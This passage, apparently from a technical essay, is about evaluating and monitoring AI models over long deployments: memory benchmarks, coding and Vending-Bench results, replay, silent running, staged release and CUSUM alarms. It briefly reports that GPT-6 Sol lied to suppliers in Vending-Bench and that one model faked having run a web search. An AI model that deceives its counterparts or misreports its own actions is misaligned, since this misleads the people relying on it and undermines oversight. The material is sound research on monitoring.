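One benchmark question is about which bank works with the user's budget app. The correct answer is ZephyrBank, but six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank, which works with a friend's app. Perfect search was enough to correct the answer for three of the six. The other three answered correctly only when given the original passages, because their notes no longer connected ZephyrBank with the user's app. A team that saw only the wrong answer might have bought a better search tool, which would have helped three of the six systems.

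The method probably understates errors in the final stage. When the model was given only the relevant passages, it failed on at most 3% of questions. When the researchers mixed the same passages into the material the agent had seen at session 50, the model failed on up to 20%, depending on the memory system. Zhu and colleagues therefore present the breakdown as a guide to where to look first, not as an exact division of the causes.

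### Wrong answers that look right

In session 4 of another history, the user mentions being loyal to a cosmetics brand called VelvetEssence and never brings it up again. The agent used a summary that GPT-6 Luna rewrote after every session, and it named the brand correctly at all six checkpoints up to session 30. Over that period the summary grew, and the line about the brand moved from 40% to 93% of the way through it. Between sessions 31 and 35, every new summary exceeded its word limit, so the software cut the excess off the end, and these cuts removed the line about the brand.

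A 30-session test of that memory would have found nothing wrong. In general, if a system's behavior can change after a given date or event, an evaluation window that ends earlier will not show the change.

A notebook kept by GPT-4o mini lost the same fact in another way. A single update after session 24 deleted 86 notes and left five. For two checkpoints, the agent replied that it had no information about a favourite brand. By session 35 it had new notes and confidently named a brand that the user's colleague liked.

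Replies that give another person's value are more dangerous than refusals, because a user who doesn't remember the answer has no reason to doubt them. When GPT-4o mini searched the raw text, it rarely declined to answer, and it gave another person's value more often as competing entries accumulated. The test may exaggerate this tendency, since its instructions ask for only a name or a number. Still, a clinic that counted only error messages and refusals could miss a drop in accuracy.

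Direct questions also make agents look more reliable than they are in use. A question such as "Who is my current nutritionist?" identifies the fact to look up. A user is more likely to ask for an email to the nutritionist, so the agent has to work out that it needs a name. When Zhu and colleagues asked for the same facts through requests of this kind, accuracy fell across the memory systems and subject areas they tested. Failed replies were usually finished-looking drafts with the wrong name, a blank or no name, and only a minority asked the user for the missing information.

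### How far AgingBench reaches

The histories are artificial, and facts such as a patient's pharmacy change more often in them than they usually would in real life. In the main runs, each changing fact goes through 24 versions, which packs about 200 sessions' worth of competing material into 50 sessions. The summaries are also limited to about 2% of the history's length, and a higher limit would presumably preserve more. Most of the models are small and cheap, and the results for the notebook and the full history show how much a better model can help.

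The same number of sessions can also span very different lengths of time. Fifty sessions would take about four months at the dialysis clinic, a week for a busy programmer, and more than four years for a patient who comes once a month. The length of a test in days is therefore a poor guide to how many sessions an agent's memory had been through when the test ended. Zhu and colleagues have not yet checked their findings against agents in real use.

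### Code that agents maintain

When an agent maintains software, its changes also stay in the code, where early mistakes can affect later tasks. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026; earlier called *EvoClaw*) divides part of the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes. In one condition, the agent gets a correct copy of the code at the start of every milestone. In the other, it builds on its own earlier work, including any bugs.

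The leading models scored over 80% when they worked from correct copies of the code. When they built on their own earlier work, the best score was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93% to 21% on scikit-learn, a machine learning library. Both conditions use the same milestones, so harder tasks can't explain the gap. The agents kept adding features at a nearly steady rate, but they broke old ones faster than they repaired them.

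The scores probably make the software look worse than it was. The score for a milestone combines the share of new features that work with the share of changed test results that are improvements. An average milestone has 17 tests for new features and 6,218 for old ones. An agent that passes 16 of the new-feature tests but breaks 30 of the old ones (about 0.5%) scores 52%.

A model chosen for its results on isolated tasks could do worse on long projects. GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 specialised for programming, scored 13% on its own earlier work, compared with 23% for the general model. Deng and colleagues infer that tuning a model for isolated tasks does not necessarily help on long projects. The gap is narrowing in newer models, though. Claude Opus rose from 26% to 36% in a single update, and all the models tested date from early 2026 or before.

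*EvoWeb* (2026) found a similar pattern in 32 web applications that agents extended through 320 successive requests. Runtime errors became more frequent as requests accumulated, and agents did worse on later requests that depended on more of the earlier ones. Some of those requests may simply have been harder.

Neither benchmark shows that the agents themselves got worse. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a codebase can change while the agent working on it stays the same. Either way, a team that tests an agent on one clean task at a time will not see how the agent's hundredth change affects the first 99.

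### A simulated year of business

The evidence from Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business, has changed a great deal in less than two years. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that every model had runs that broke down, with agents misreading delivery schedules, forgetting orders, or getting stuck in loops from which they rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with when the model's context (the text it can take in at once) filled up, so a shortage of memory did not seem to be the cause.

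The current version, *Vending-Bench 2* by Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business settings, lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Agents start with $500 and have to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Andon Labs, the best models keep working at a steady rate all year and show no sign of decline. Long use therefore doesn't always make an agent worse, but these agents still aren't very good at the task. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the best model, GPT-6 Astra, ended the year with an average of $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* quotes an estimate of about $63,000 for a strong human strategy.

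A newer version of a model did not always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 over six simulated years, compared with $11,182 for Opus 5. The leaderboard lists a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5, so the difference could be chance. The final balance also doesn't show how an agent earned the money. GPT-6 Sol made 93% as much as Astra for an eighth of the running cost, but it lied to suppliers. Andon Labs reports that Astra never did. A company that replaced Astra with Sol based on the balances might have trouble with its suppliers if they discovered the lies.

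A simulated year lets a team test a full one-year decision horizon before release, but only with the surprises that the designers thought to include. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* removes that limit by having agents think up and run real businesses. These grow in real time, however, and the early ones have made too few sales to show a trend. One, which offers same-day funeral programmes, has made two sales and lost $503.

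## What a longer evaluation must cover

A year in which nothing changes tests a candidate model less thoroughly than a month in which the hospital laboratory replaces its analyser, new nurses start work and many patients are admitted with flu. A team planning a longer evaluation should therefore count the changes it has observed and the cases with complete outcomes, as well as the days.

### The checklist

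| What the evaluation should include | Reason |
|---|---|
| A full seasonal cycle, or its equivalent in past data | Winter changes who comes in and how many of them deteriorate |
| At least one upgrade of each input source | An upgrade can shift readings on which only the candidate relies |
| A staff rotation | Nurses who have never worked without the alert may check less |
| The fading of early attention | Careful nurses can make up for the candidate's misses at first |
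| Outcomes old enough to be known | Deaths within 90 days take 90 days to count |
| One retraining cycle | The next version will learn from records that this one has influenced |

The hospital's evaluation doesn't need to cover an upgrade that can't affect the two versions differently. For example, a new potassium test doesn't matter if neither version uses potassium results. The hospital can't leave out the decline in nurses' attention on these grounds, because the gap between the versions grows when nurses catch fewer of both versions' misses. The decline has no set end date, so the hospital would have to track how often alerts lead to visits and wait until that rate levels off.

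Retraining belongs on the list, even though a retrained model is a new candidate with its own test, because the hospital is choosing a product that the vendor will retrain. The records for that retraining begin to change on the first day of use. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of ASPRE, a score for a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. Women with high scores get aspirin, which lowers their risk, so a model retrained on their records would underestimate the risk to similar women.

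If the next retraining is three years away, the hospital can ask the vendor to retrain a copy of the model on the first year's records. The hospital can then check whether the copy predicts much lower risks than the original does for the kinds of patients nurses now visit most.

### What waiting costs

If a relevant change happens once every 90 days on average, as in the earlier example, the probability of seeing at least one within t days is 1 − exp(−t/90). An evaluation would have to run for 90 × ln 20, or about 270 days, to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

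That is the wait for one change of any kind. If three input sources each change every 90 days on average, an evaluation must run about 367 days to have a 95% chance of seeing all three change. If a single source changes once a year on average, the same chance of seeing it change requires 365 × ln 20, or 1,093 days, which is the hospital's whole decision horizon.

A candidate model may be out of date by the time a long evaluation ends. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) covers four OpenAI models in the GPT-5 series that went into use between August 2025 and March 2026. A 270-day test of the first would have ended after the fourth was released. A team that releases models this often has to get most of its coverage some other way.

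### Replaying past data in time order

In a replay, the hospital freezes both versions, feeds them last year's records in the order they arrived, and compares the predictions with what happened. Each version should get only the data that was available at the time of the prediction. If the laboratory corrected a blood result a day later, the replay should use the uncorrected one. The hospital can cover a winter, a change of diagnosis codes and a year of completed outcomes in an afternoon.

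A replay overstates a candidate model's performance if the model was trained on the same records. The vendor can avoid this by training the same design on data that end a year earlier, though this tests the design and not the exact model on offer.

Williams and colleagues tested a form of replay on ChatGPT. They took real conversations with one model, cut each off after a message from the user, and had the next model write the reply. Automatic graders measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and the researchers compared these with the rates after release. Among kinds whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, replay was right about the direction of the change 84% of the time. The usual alternative, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For that content, it was right 54% of the time, compared with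 92% for replay. Replay was less useful when rates changed less than 1.5-fold. For GPT-5.4, it predicted the rate better than assuming no change in only three of nine such cases.

Replay's worst error was on a behavior in which the model used the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the true rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system. They estimate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This gives the hospital a reason to replay records through the real data pipeline instead of using a tidy research database.

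They also found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed its standing instructions during those periods, which may explain part of the variation. Either way, a team that compares one version's results from March with another's from April may mostly be measuring differences between the months. A replay avoids this by giving both versions the same cases.

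An evaluation will usually miss very rare failures. A replay of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million.

Replay also can't reproduce how people would have reacted. Suppose the candidate model would have flagged a patient last March that the incumbent missed. Replay counts this as a catch, but nobody knows whether a nurse would have come, whether the visit would have helped, or whether the nurse would have started ignoring the candidate's alerts after a month of false alarms.

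### Running silently beside the incumbent

In silent running, the candidate scores live patients but nurses don't see its alerts. The hospital did this for the first two weeks of its test. Live data arrive late, incomplete and in unexpected formats, and these problems may not show up in a replay of stored records.

*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts kidney obstruction in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, in silent running. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent data. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports experiments on upgrades to AI components of robots and similar systems. Of the regressions detected before activation, isolated tests caught 60% and silent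 running caught the other 40%. One kind of regression, unstable retrying after a failure, appeared only with live timing.

Silent running finds everyday faults quickly, then finds fewer new ones as it continues. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a checker that looks for suspicious repetition in the data behind an AI agent's work. On its first live day, it wrongly flagged star ratings that about ten sources repeated for good reason. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the checker then ran for 26 days without an alarm. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, that record is still consistent with false alarms on up to 11% of days.

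A longer evaluation must also account for updates to the incumbent. *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (2026), a study of forecasting models for cryptocurrency markets, argues that a candidate should have to beat the most recently updated version of the incumbent on the day of release. If the hospital recalibrates the incumbent every quarter, beating last year's version is weak evidence that the candidate is better than the current one.

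This method also can't measure people's reactions, since nobody sees the candidate's alerts. Agents are harder to test this way, because they can't edit files or send messages without real effects. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When this model could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, a library of past responses and read-only network services, a judge trying to identify the real session chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Without these aids, the judge chose the imitation 11.6% of the time.

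### Injecting a fault

The hospital can test how higher readings would affect both versions before a new analyser arrives. It can take 2,000 past patients with known outcomes, score them with both versions, raise every result of one blood test by 5%, and score them again. Suppose the candidate's errors rise from 90 to 150 and the incumbent's from 100 to 108. The candidate made ten fewer errors than the incumbent on the original data but makes 42 more on the altered data. Differences between patients can't explain this change, because all four counts come from the same people. The unaltered run serves as the paired control. AgingBench used the same idea when it replaced the model in one of two parallel runs.

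The same method works for missing inputs, delayed results and changed units. It covers only the faults that people think of, at the strength they choose. The laboratory can help them choose a realistic strength by running the same blood samples through the old and new analysers to measure the actual shift.

### Simulating shifts already seen in use

A team can also take its faults from live data. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, propose a way to do this while recent outcomes are still unknown:

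1. Start with older records whose outcomes are known.
2. Use the pipeline's own logs to find what has changed, such as the share of records for which a lookup failed.
3. Reproduce that fault in the older records, at the rate seen now.
4. Give more weight to older records that resemble today's population, judging resemblance only by inputs that the fault has not touched.
5. Run the model on the altered records and score it against the known outcomes.

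The method covers six kinds of fault: a missing field, a failed lookup in another table, an outdated snapshot, a delayed event stream, a changed conversion, and a new version of the whole calculation.

Steps 3 and 4 are separate because a fault and a real change can look identical in the data. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel. If a lookup fails and the pipeline fills in zeros, busy listeners look like people who have stopped listening. When listening really had fallen, a method that assumes a changed population estimated the model's F1 score to within 1 point. When a failed lookup was the cause, the same method's estimate was off by 16 points, compared with 9 points when no adjustment was made.

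The next table shows the average error in the estimated accuracy of the cancellation models, in percentage points. The researchers injected the faults into real data whose population was also changing.

| Fault | No adjustment | Fault only | Population only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | 13.5 | 12.3 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Out-of-date inputs | 12.6 | 12.7 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Changed conversions | 13.5 | 13.2 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

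Most of the improvement came from adjusting for the changed population, so injected faults alone would have given a poor estimate here. The benefit was less consistent on other data, and for one measure of loan-default models, making no adjustment sometimes worked best.

Leest and colleagues also followed one cancellation model for 12 weeks, with outcomes arriving after 37 days. In week 6, a lookup was failing for a substantial share of customers, but fixing it would have helped little. Fixing a changed payment conversion would have helped most. In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate, made by reweighting old records, did not show the drop. The cancellation rate had nearly doubled in a week, and nobody established why. Reweighting assumes that similar customers still behave as they used to, so it can't detect a change in that behaviour.

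The paper tests one model at a time. To choose between two versions, the hospital would run both on the same altered and reweighted records.

### What only real time can show

None of these methods shows how nurses' attention fades, what newcomers learn, or what happens after a kind of change nobody has seen before. A longer live evaluation also includes more of the people who rarely use the system. Sigerson and colleagues point out that short experiments over-represent highly active users. Someone who opens an app once every 60 days has slightly less than an even chance of being in a 28-day test.

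Sigerson and colleagues call long-term holdbacks the gold standard for measuring long-term effects. To run one, the hospital would choose wards at random, leave them on the incumbent model for a year, and compare their patients' outcomes with those on the other wards.

A small holdback may miss a regression that a larger one would detect. The hospital admits about 26,000 patients a year, of whom about 5% deteriorate. With 10% of patients on the incumbent, a year's data would be enough to reliably detect a rise to about 6.3%, which is 300 extra deteriorations among the other 90%. With an equal split, it would be enough to detect a rise to about 5.8%, or 100 extra deteriorations. Both figures assume that the hospital assigns patients individually. Assigning whole wards would require more patients to detect the same rise, because patients on the same ward resemble one another.

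A holdback group that stays on the incumbent model doesn't provide clean records for retraining, since the incumbent's alerts also change outcomes. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose giving a separate group ordinary care without a risk score and training the next version on that group's records. The group has to be large enough to produce an accurate model but no larger, because its members go without the score.

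**Staged release.** Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* describes sending an update to successively larger groups, with ample "bake time" (the soak periods mentioned earlier) between them. For a website that might crash, a soak period of hours may be enough. The hospital needs at least its seven-day label lag plus the time to collect enough patients, because until the outcomes arrive it can detect only crashes and complaints.

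*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses mathematically how fast a new technology should spread. In its model, people learn about the technology both by using it more widely and by waiting, and wider use can't be undone. A regulator gets the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer privately knows, by limiting how fast use may grow and adjusting that limit as evidence comes in. Some side effects in the model appear only after enough time has passed, so a bigger rollout can't always replace a longer one. The case for a strict limit is weaker at the hospital because it can switch back.

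**Measuring staff without the tool.** Every quarter, the hospital could give a random sample of nurses the charts of 20 past patients, with no alerts, and ask whom they would visit. This puts no current patient at risk. The first round has to come before the release, or the hospital could miss an early decline in performance like the one in the Polish colonoscopy study. Later rounds should happen while the software is in ordinary use, because the effect may fade once the software is gone. Nurses who know they are being tested may try harder than usual, so the results would probably understate any loss of attention.

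### Objections to a longer evaluation

A longer evaluation delays the benefits of a better system. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* reports an estimate that introducing driverless cars when they are just better than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. This is a strong argument against delay when the new system is known to be better, but a team can't be sure of that when a regression may be hidden. The argument still applies when a short test shows a large benefit. If the new system clearly prevented a quarter of deaths, it would be wrong to withhold it for a year in case its advantage later shrank slightly.

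Holdbacks keep people on what may be a worse version. If the hospital can't tell which version is better, it isn't knowingly giving either group worse care, and it can end the comparison when the answer becomes clear. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that avoiding a holdout can even be unethical, because a holdout limits the harm to its own members, while a model biased by retraining affects everybody. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the total harm from a well-sized holdout grows no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the population. Eight times as many patients would then mean at most about four times the total harm, or half as much per patient. By contrast, the harm from a persistently biased model grows in proportion to N. The proof assumes that risks drift over time and that a more accurate score leads to better treatment, which may not happen if nurses are overworked.

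Frequent updates make it hard to tell which change caused a result in a long evaluation. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* contrasts cloud services, which change continually, with the traditional approach of testing for a long time and then avoiding changes. After a year of monthly updates, a holdback compares the incumbent with a sequence of 12 candidates. Sigerson and colleagues list separating the effects of such updates as an unsolved problem, and add that an algorithm that keeps learning from its users will change even if nobody works on it. The year-long comparison still tests the policy of accepting updates, and a short randomised test of each update can help show which ones mattered.

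Fewer updates would also help. In the loan study described earlier, Rahman and Tabassum compared yearly retraining with retraining only when the data had shifted enough. Assuming one retraining costs as much as five recalibrations, the second approach cut the cost of updating by about 73%, with a modest loss in ranking performance. They chose that ratio themselves and picked the settings for the second approach using the same nine years of data as the comparison, so the saving may be smaller elsewhere.

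### When to stop waiting

A simple rule compares the harm that more waiting would prevent with the benefit it would withhold. Wait another m months if

p × L > (1 − p) × b × m

p is the probability that the candidate has a serious fault that the extra time would reveal. L is the total harm such a fault would do from full release until somebody noticed and reversed it. b is the monthly benefit of a sound candidate.

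Suppose a sound candidate catches four more patients a month than the incumbent and a faulty one catches ten fewer. If the candidate is sound, evaluating it for another three months means missing 12 patients it would have caught. If the hospital would not review its decision for three years, L, the number of patients missed by deploying a faulty candidate, is 360, and waiting is worthwhile whenever p, the probability of a fault, is above about 3%. If the hospital could detect the fault and switch back within two months, L is only 20, and p would have to be above about 38%.

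Ease of reversal can therefore matter more than the exact probability of a fault, which the hospital can only guess. For switching back to be a real option, the incumbent must stay installed and maintained, and staff must still know how to use it. L must also include harm that switching back can't undo, such as a death or an agent's deletion of a fact from its only copy of a patient's notes.

The rule also implies that waiting is pointless for a fault that appears only in use, because three more months before release can't reveal it and p is therefore zero. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* similarly concludes that, for society as a whole, learning about harms only by using AI generally favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible. For the hospital, the same reasoning favours an early release to a few wards.

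### A plan for the hospital alert

Suppose the hospital has 20 wards and receives the candidate in late summer.

| Weeks | What the hospital does | What this covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Asks suppliers for upgrade dates, replays last year's records, injects faults, and gives nurses the first chart test. Runs the candidate silently for four weeks, then waits a week for outcomes. | Past seasons, foreseeable faults, live data |
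| 6–8 | Shows the candidate's alerts on four randomly chosen wards | Obvious faults in use, first reactions |
| 9–34 | Expands to ten wards and repeats the chart test every quarter | Winter, fading attention, new nurses |
| 35–52 | Expands to 16 wards if the candidate is doing at least as well. Repeats the injected-fault test with real readings from any new equipment. | The rest of the year, input upgrades |
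| 53–65 | Keeps four wards on the incumbent while the last 90-day outcomes arrive. The vendor rehearses retraining. | Late outcomes, the retraining cycle |

Both versions score every patient throughout, so the hospital can compare their predictions as well as the wards' outcomes. Before week 1, the hospital writes down which results would make it switch back, including limits on calibration error and missed deteriorations. In week 65, it either moves the last four wards to the candidate or returns all 20 to the incumbent. If it keeps the candidate, the incumbent stays installed, and alarms partly replace the holdback.

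If the candidate catches four more patients a month, the plan will catch about 25 fewer patients than releasing it everywhere on day 1. With a 10% chance of a fault that causes ten more missed patients a month, leaving the choice unreviewed for three years would miss an expected 36 patients. The plan is therefore modestly better than going three years without a review. A hospital that could reliably spot such a fault within two months should shorten the plan, probably by expanding to 16 wards soon after winter.

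## Checking after release

The plan above keeps some wards on the incumbent for 65 weeks. The hospital could instead release the candidate everywhere after a few weeks, keep testing its results, and switch back if they get worse. In the stopping rule, this reduces L, the harm a fault does before somebody reverses it, but only if the test detects the fault soon enough.

Telemetry may give the first warning, since missing and late inputs increased before or alongside the loss of calibration in the four hospital systems Kopanitsa studied. But it can't show how many more patients the software gets wrong, so the hospital also needs data on patient outcomes.

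### The CUSUM alarm

A weekly error rate, like any short sliding window, is too noisy to reveal a small decline quickly. A *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries the evidence over from one case to the next:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + z_t)

C_t is the running total after case t, and it starts at zero. The score z_t is the logarithm of a ratio: how likely this outcome is at the error rate the hospital wants to detect, divided by how likely it is at the normal rate. For a rise from 5% to 6%:

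- an error adds ln(0.06/0.05), or 0.182
- a correct prediction adds ln(0.94/0.95), or −0.0106

About 17 correct predictions cancel one error. At the normal error rate, there are 19 correct predictions for every error, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At a 6% error rate, there are fewer than 16, so the total climbs. When it crosses a set limit, the hospital investigates. The total can't fall below zero, so a long good period doesn't delay the detection of a later decline.

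A higher limit means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, give the standard approximation for the best achievable delay, counted in cases:

delay ≈ ln(γ) / KL

Here γ is the average number of cases between false alarms. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount by which the total climbs per case after the change:

KL = 0.06 × ln(0.06/0.05) + 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.95) ≈ 0.00099

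Suppose a team accepts one false alarm per 1,000 days. With 1,000 cases a day, γ is 1,000,000 and its logarithm is 13.8, so detection takes about 13,900 cases, or 14 days. With 200 cases a day, γ is 200,000 and detection takes about 12,300 cases, or 61 days.

These figures are cautious. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) proves that a limit of ln(γ) guarantees an average of at least γ cases between false alarms, but in this example the true interval would be far longer, so the team could use a lower limit. The last column below uses a closer approximation by David Siegmund, which Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024) use in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*.

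| Cases a day | Delay with the guaranteed limit | Delay with exactly one false alarm per 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 days | 6 days |
| 200 | 61 days | 21 days |
| 71 (the hospital) | 158 days | 45 days |

With its seven-day label lag, the hospital would detect the rise after about 52 days, just within the two months that made a short evaluation reasonable under the stopping rule. If the hospital tracked deaths within 90 days instead, the same rise would take about 135 days to detect.

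The delay grows with the logarithm of γ, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 2,300 cases to it. Detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5% takes about four times as long as detecting a rise to 6%, even with a chart designed for the smaller rise. On the chart designed for 6%, the total would hardly climb at 5.4%, because it climbs only when the error rate exceeds about 5.5%. The slowly worsening candidate described earlier, which gains 0.2 percentage points of error a month, would take more than two months to reach 5.5%.

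The chart also needs an accurate normal rate. If the hospital estimates it from the 2,000 patients in the evaluation window, the margin of error is about one percentage point either way, which is as large as the rise the hospital wants to detect. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) deals with this problem. The simplest remedy for the hospital is probably to add replayed records from the previous year, if the vendor did not train the candidate on them.

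### Looking at the results every day

Even a well-designed CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm, but ordinary significance tests raise one much sooner if a team keeps repeating them. A hospital that runs a fresh test every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls this a fundamental trap for people who monitor models.

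*Anytime-valid* methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often anybody looks. They work like a series of bets. Suppose the hospital starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on every patient that the error rate has risen to 6%. An error multiplies its money by 1.2 (0.06/0.05), and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.9895 (0.94/0.95). If the true rate is still 5%, the bets are exactly fair:

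0.05 × 1.2 + 0.95 × 0.9895 = 1

A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets is unlikely ever to become rich. By Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) applies to risk monitoring, the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. If the hospital sounds the alarm at $20, it has at most a 5% chance of ever doing so falsely, even if it checks after every patient for years.

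A single bet of this kind can shrink toward zero during a long stable period, which makes it slow to detect a later change. At 1,000 cases a day, 100 stable days would leave the hospital with almost nothing, and a rise to 6% would then take about 97 more days to trigger the alarm. One remedy is to divide the dollar among many bets that start on different days.

Farran's monitor, which checks for changes in calibration, combines many tests in a similar way. On simulated data with known changes, its detection rates were competitive with the best alternatives, but it was much slower when the drift affected only part of the data.

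The lifetime guarantee does not always slow detection. *Who Drifted* (2026) concerns systems in which one language model grades another's answers, and the grader may become stricter or more lenient. The researchers compared three ways of detecting this on two datasets. A rolling z-test, which they describe as the industry default, raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of runs where nothing had changed. Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, was tuned in advance to avoid false alarms and detected a subtle shift toward leniency in 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on the other. The anytime-valid test detected it in 97% and 83%, with false alarms in about 3% of runs.

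### Combining true and model-made labels

The hospital learns every patient's outcome within a week. A company that runs a chatbot may have to pay an expert to judge each answer, so it has true labels for only a few. It could have a second model label the rest, but that model makes mistakes too.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the few true labels to correct the many model-made ones:

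estimated error = η × U + (T − η × M)

U is the error rate on the unlabelled cases, measured against the second model's labels. T is the error rate on the labelled cases, measured against the true labels, and M is the error rate on those same cases, measured against the second model's labels. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the second model's labels.

Suppose the second model marks 8% of 1,500 answers as wrong. Experts check another 100 answers and find seven wrong, while the second model marks nine of the same 100 as wrong. With η at 1, the estimated error rate is 8% + (7% − 9%), or 6%. The 1,500 answers reduce random error, and the 100 expert-checked answers remove the second model's bias. The estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, but a poor model adds little or no precision.

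The alarm sounds when the deployed model's average error since monitoring began is clearly above its original level plus a set tolerance. An anytime-valid bound determines what counts as clearly above, so the guarantee against false alarms requires no assumptions about the second model.

In the experiments, each time step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. The researchers gradually added noise to an image classifier's inputs, and its average error crossed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for true labels alone. A method that used no true labels after release never raised the alarm. In a test with a language model that answers questions, the error crossed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, and true labels alone did so at about step 530.

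The model-made labels therefore cut the delay by about a fifth in the first test and an eighth in the second. Most of the experiments allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A hospital might find that too high, and a stricter limit would delay the alarm further. Because the method averages everything since monitoring began, it also has the weakness of the cumulative windows described earlier.

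The method adjusts η using a fixed window of recent steps. Zhang and colleagues found that short windows worked better for abrupt changes and long ones for gradual changes. They settled on 60 steps, though the results did not depend strongly on this choice. The window controls only how much the method relies on model-made labels, so the finding doesn't show how long a team should evaluate a candidate. It does illustrate a general problem for monitoring, because the best setting depends on the kind of change, which hasn't happened yet.

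Model-made labels help more when true labels are scarce than when true labels are late. Correcting the estimate requires some true labels from the same period, so if every outcome takes 90 days to arrive, the corrected estimate describes performance from 90 days ago.

### A decline is not always a regression

All these alarms compare a model with its own past performance. Suppose the candidate and the incumbent both had a 5% error rate at release. The table shows four situations a year later.

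| Candidate's error | What the incumbent's would be | Does an alarm on the candidate sound? | Is the candidate a regression? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| 6% | 6% | Yes | No |
| 6% | 7% | Yes | No, it is now the better version |
| 5% | 4% | No | Yes |

In the first three rows, the alarm correctly signals a decline, but switching back would help only in the first and would do harm in the third. In the fourth row, patients have become easier to predict, but only the incumbent's performance would have improved, so no alarm sounds.

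At Vanderbilt, an alarm would also have sounded when the hospital began applying its suicide-risk model to a broader population. Tracking the original population separately, as Davis and colleagues did, avoids this. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) presents a monitor for loan-risk models that detects changes in which loans default but not changes in the overall default rate. A recession that raised every borrower's risk in proportion would probably not trigger it. Neither method shows how the old version would have performed.

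The most direct solution is to keep the incumbent running silently and run a CUSUM chart on only the patients for whom exactly one version is wrong. Suppose each version is at first wrong on 1% of patients whom the other gets right, and the candidate's figure then rises to 2%, raising its total error from 5% to 6%. With one false alarm per 1,000 days, this chart would detect the change in about 29 days, plus label lag, instead of 45. A virus that made both versions wrong about the same patients would not affect the chart.

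However, nurses now act on the candidate's alerts, which biases the records against it, as in the second fortnight of the original test. The chart could therefore raise an alarm because the candidate is working well. Withholding the candidate from randomly chosen wards would give a fairer comparison.

A *fixed reference set* takes fewer resources. The hospital stores a few thousand old cases with known outcomes and runs them through the live system every week. Because the cases stay the same, a change in the results means that something in the system has changed. The continuous tests that Anthropic promised to run on its live systems could work this way. If the hospital also runs the incumbent on the same cases through the same pipeline, it can see whether a new fault hurts one version more than the other. However, a reference set can't reveal a regression caused by new kinds of patients,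 because it contains only old cases.

A reference set also helps when the grading model may have changed. In *Who Drifted*, the grading model repeatedly scores the same stored items. If those scores fall, the grading model has become stricter, and a fall in the monitored system's scores may not mean that the system got worse.

### Retraining as a response

An alarm does not show whether to repair an input, recalibrate the model, retrain it or return to the previous version. In *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026) propose three levels of alert, which lead respectively to investigation, recalibration and a return to the previous version. They suggest a review when AUC falls by more than 5% or the calibration slope changes by more than 20%.

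Kopanitsa's System A shows why a hospital would need both limits. Between validation and the later months of use, its AUC fell by 4.9% and its calibration slope by 30%. Only the fall in slope would have triggered a review. In the first six months, the slope fell by only 13%, and neither limit would have been reached. Al-Horani and Tadesse advise each institution to set its own limits.

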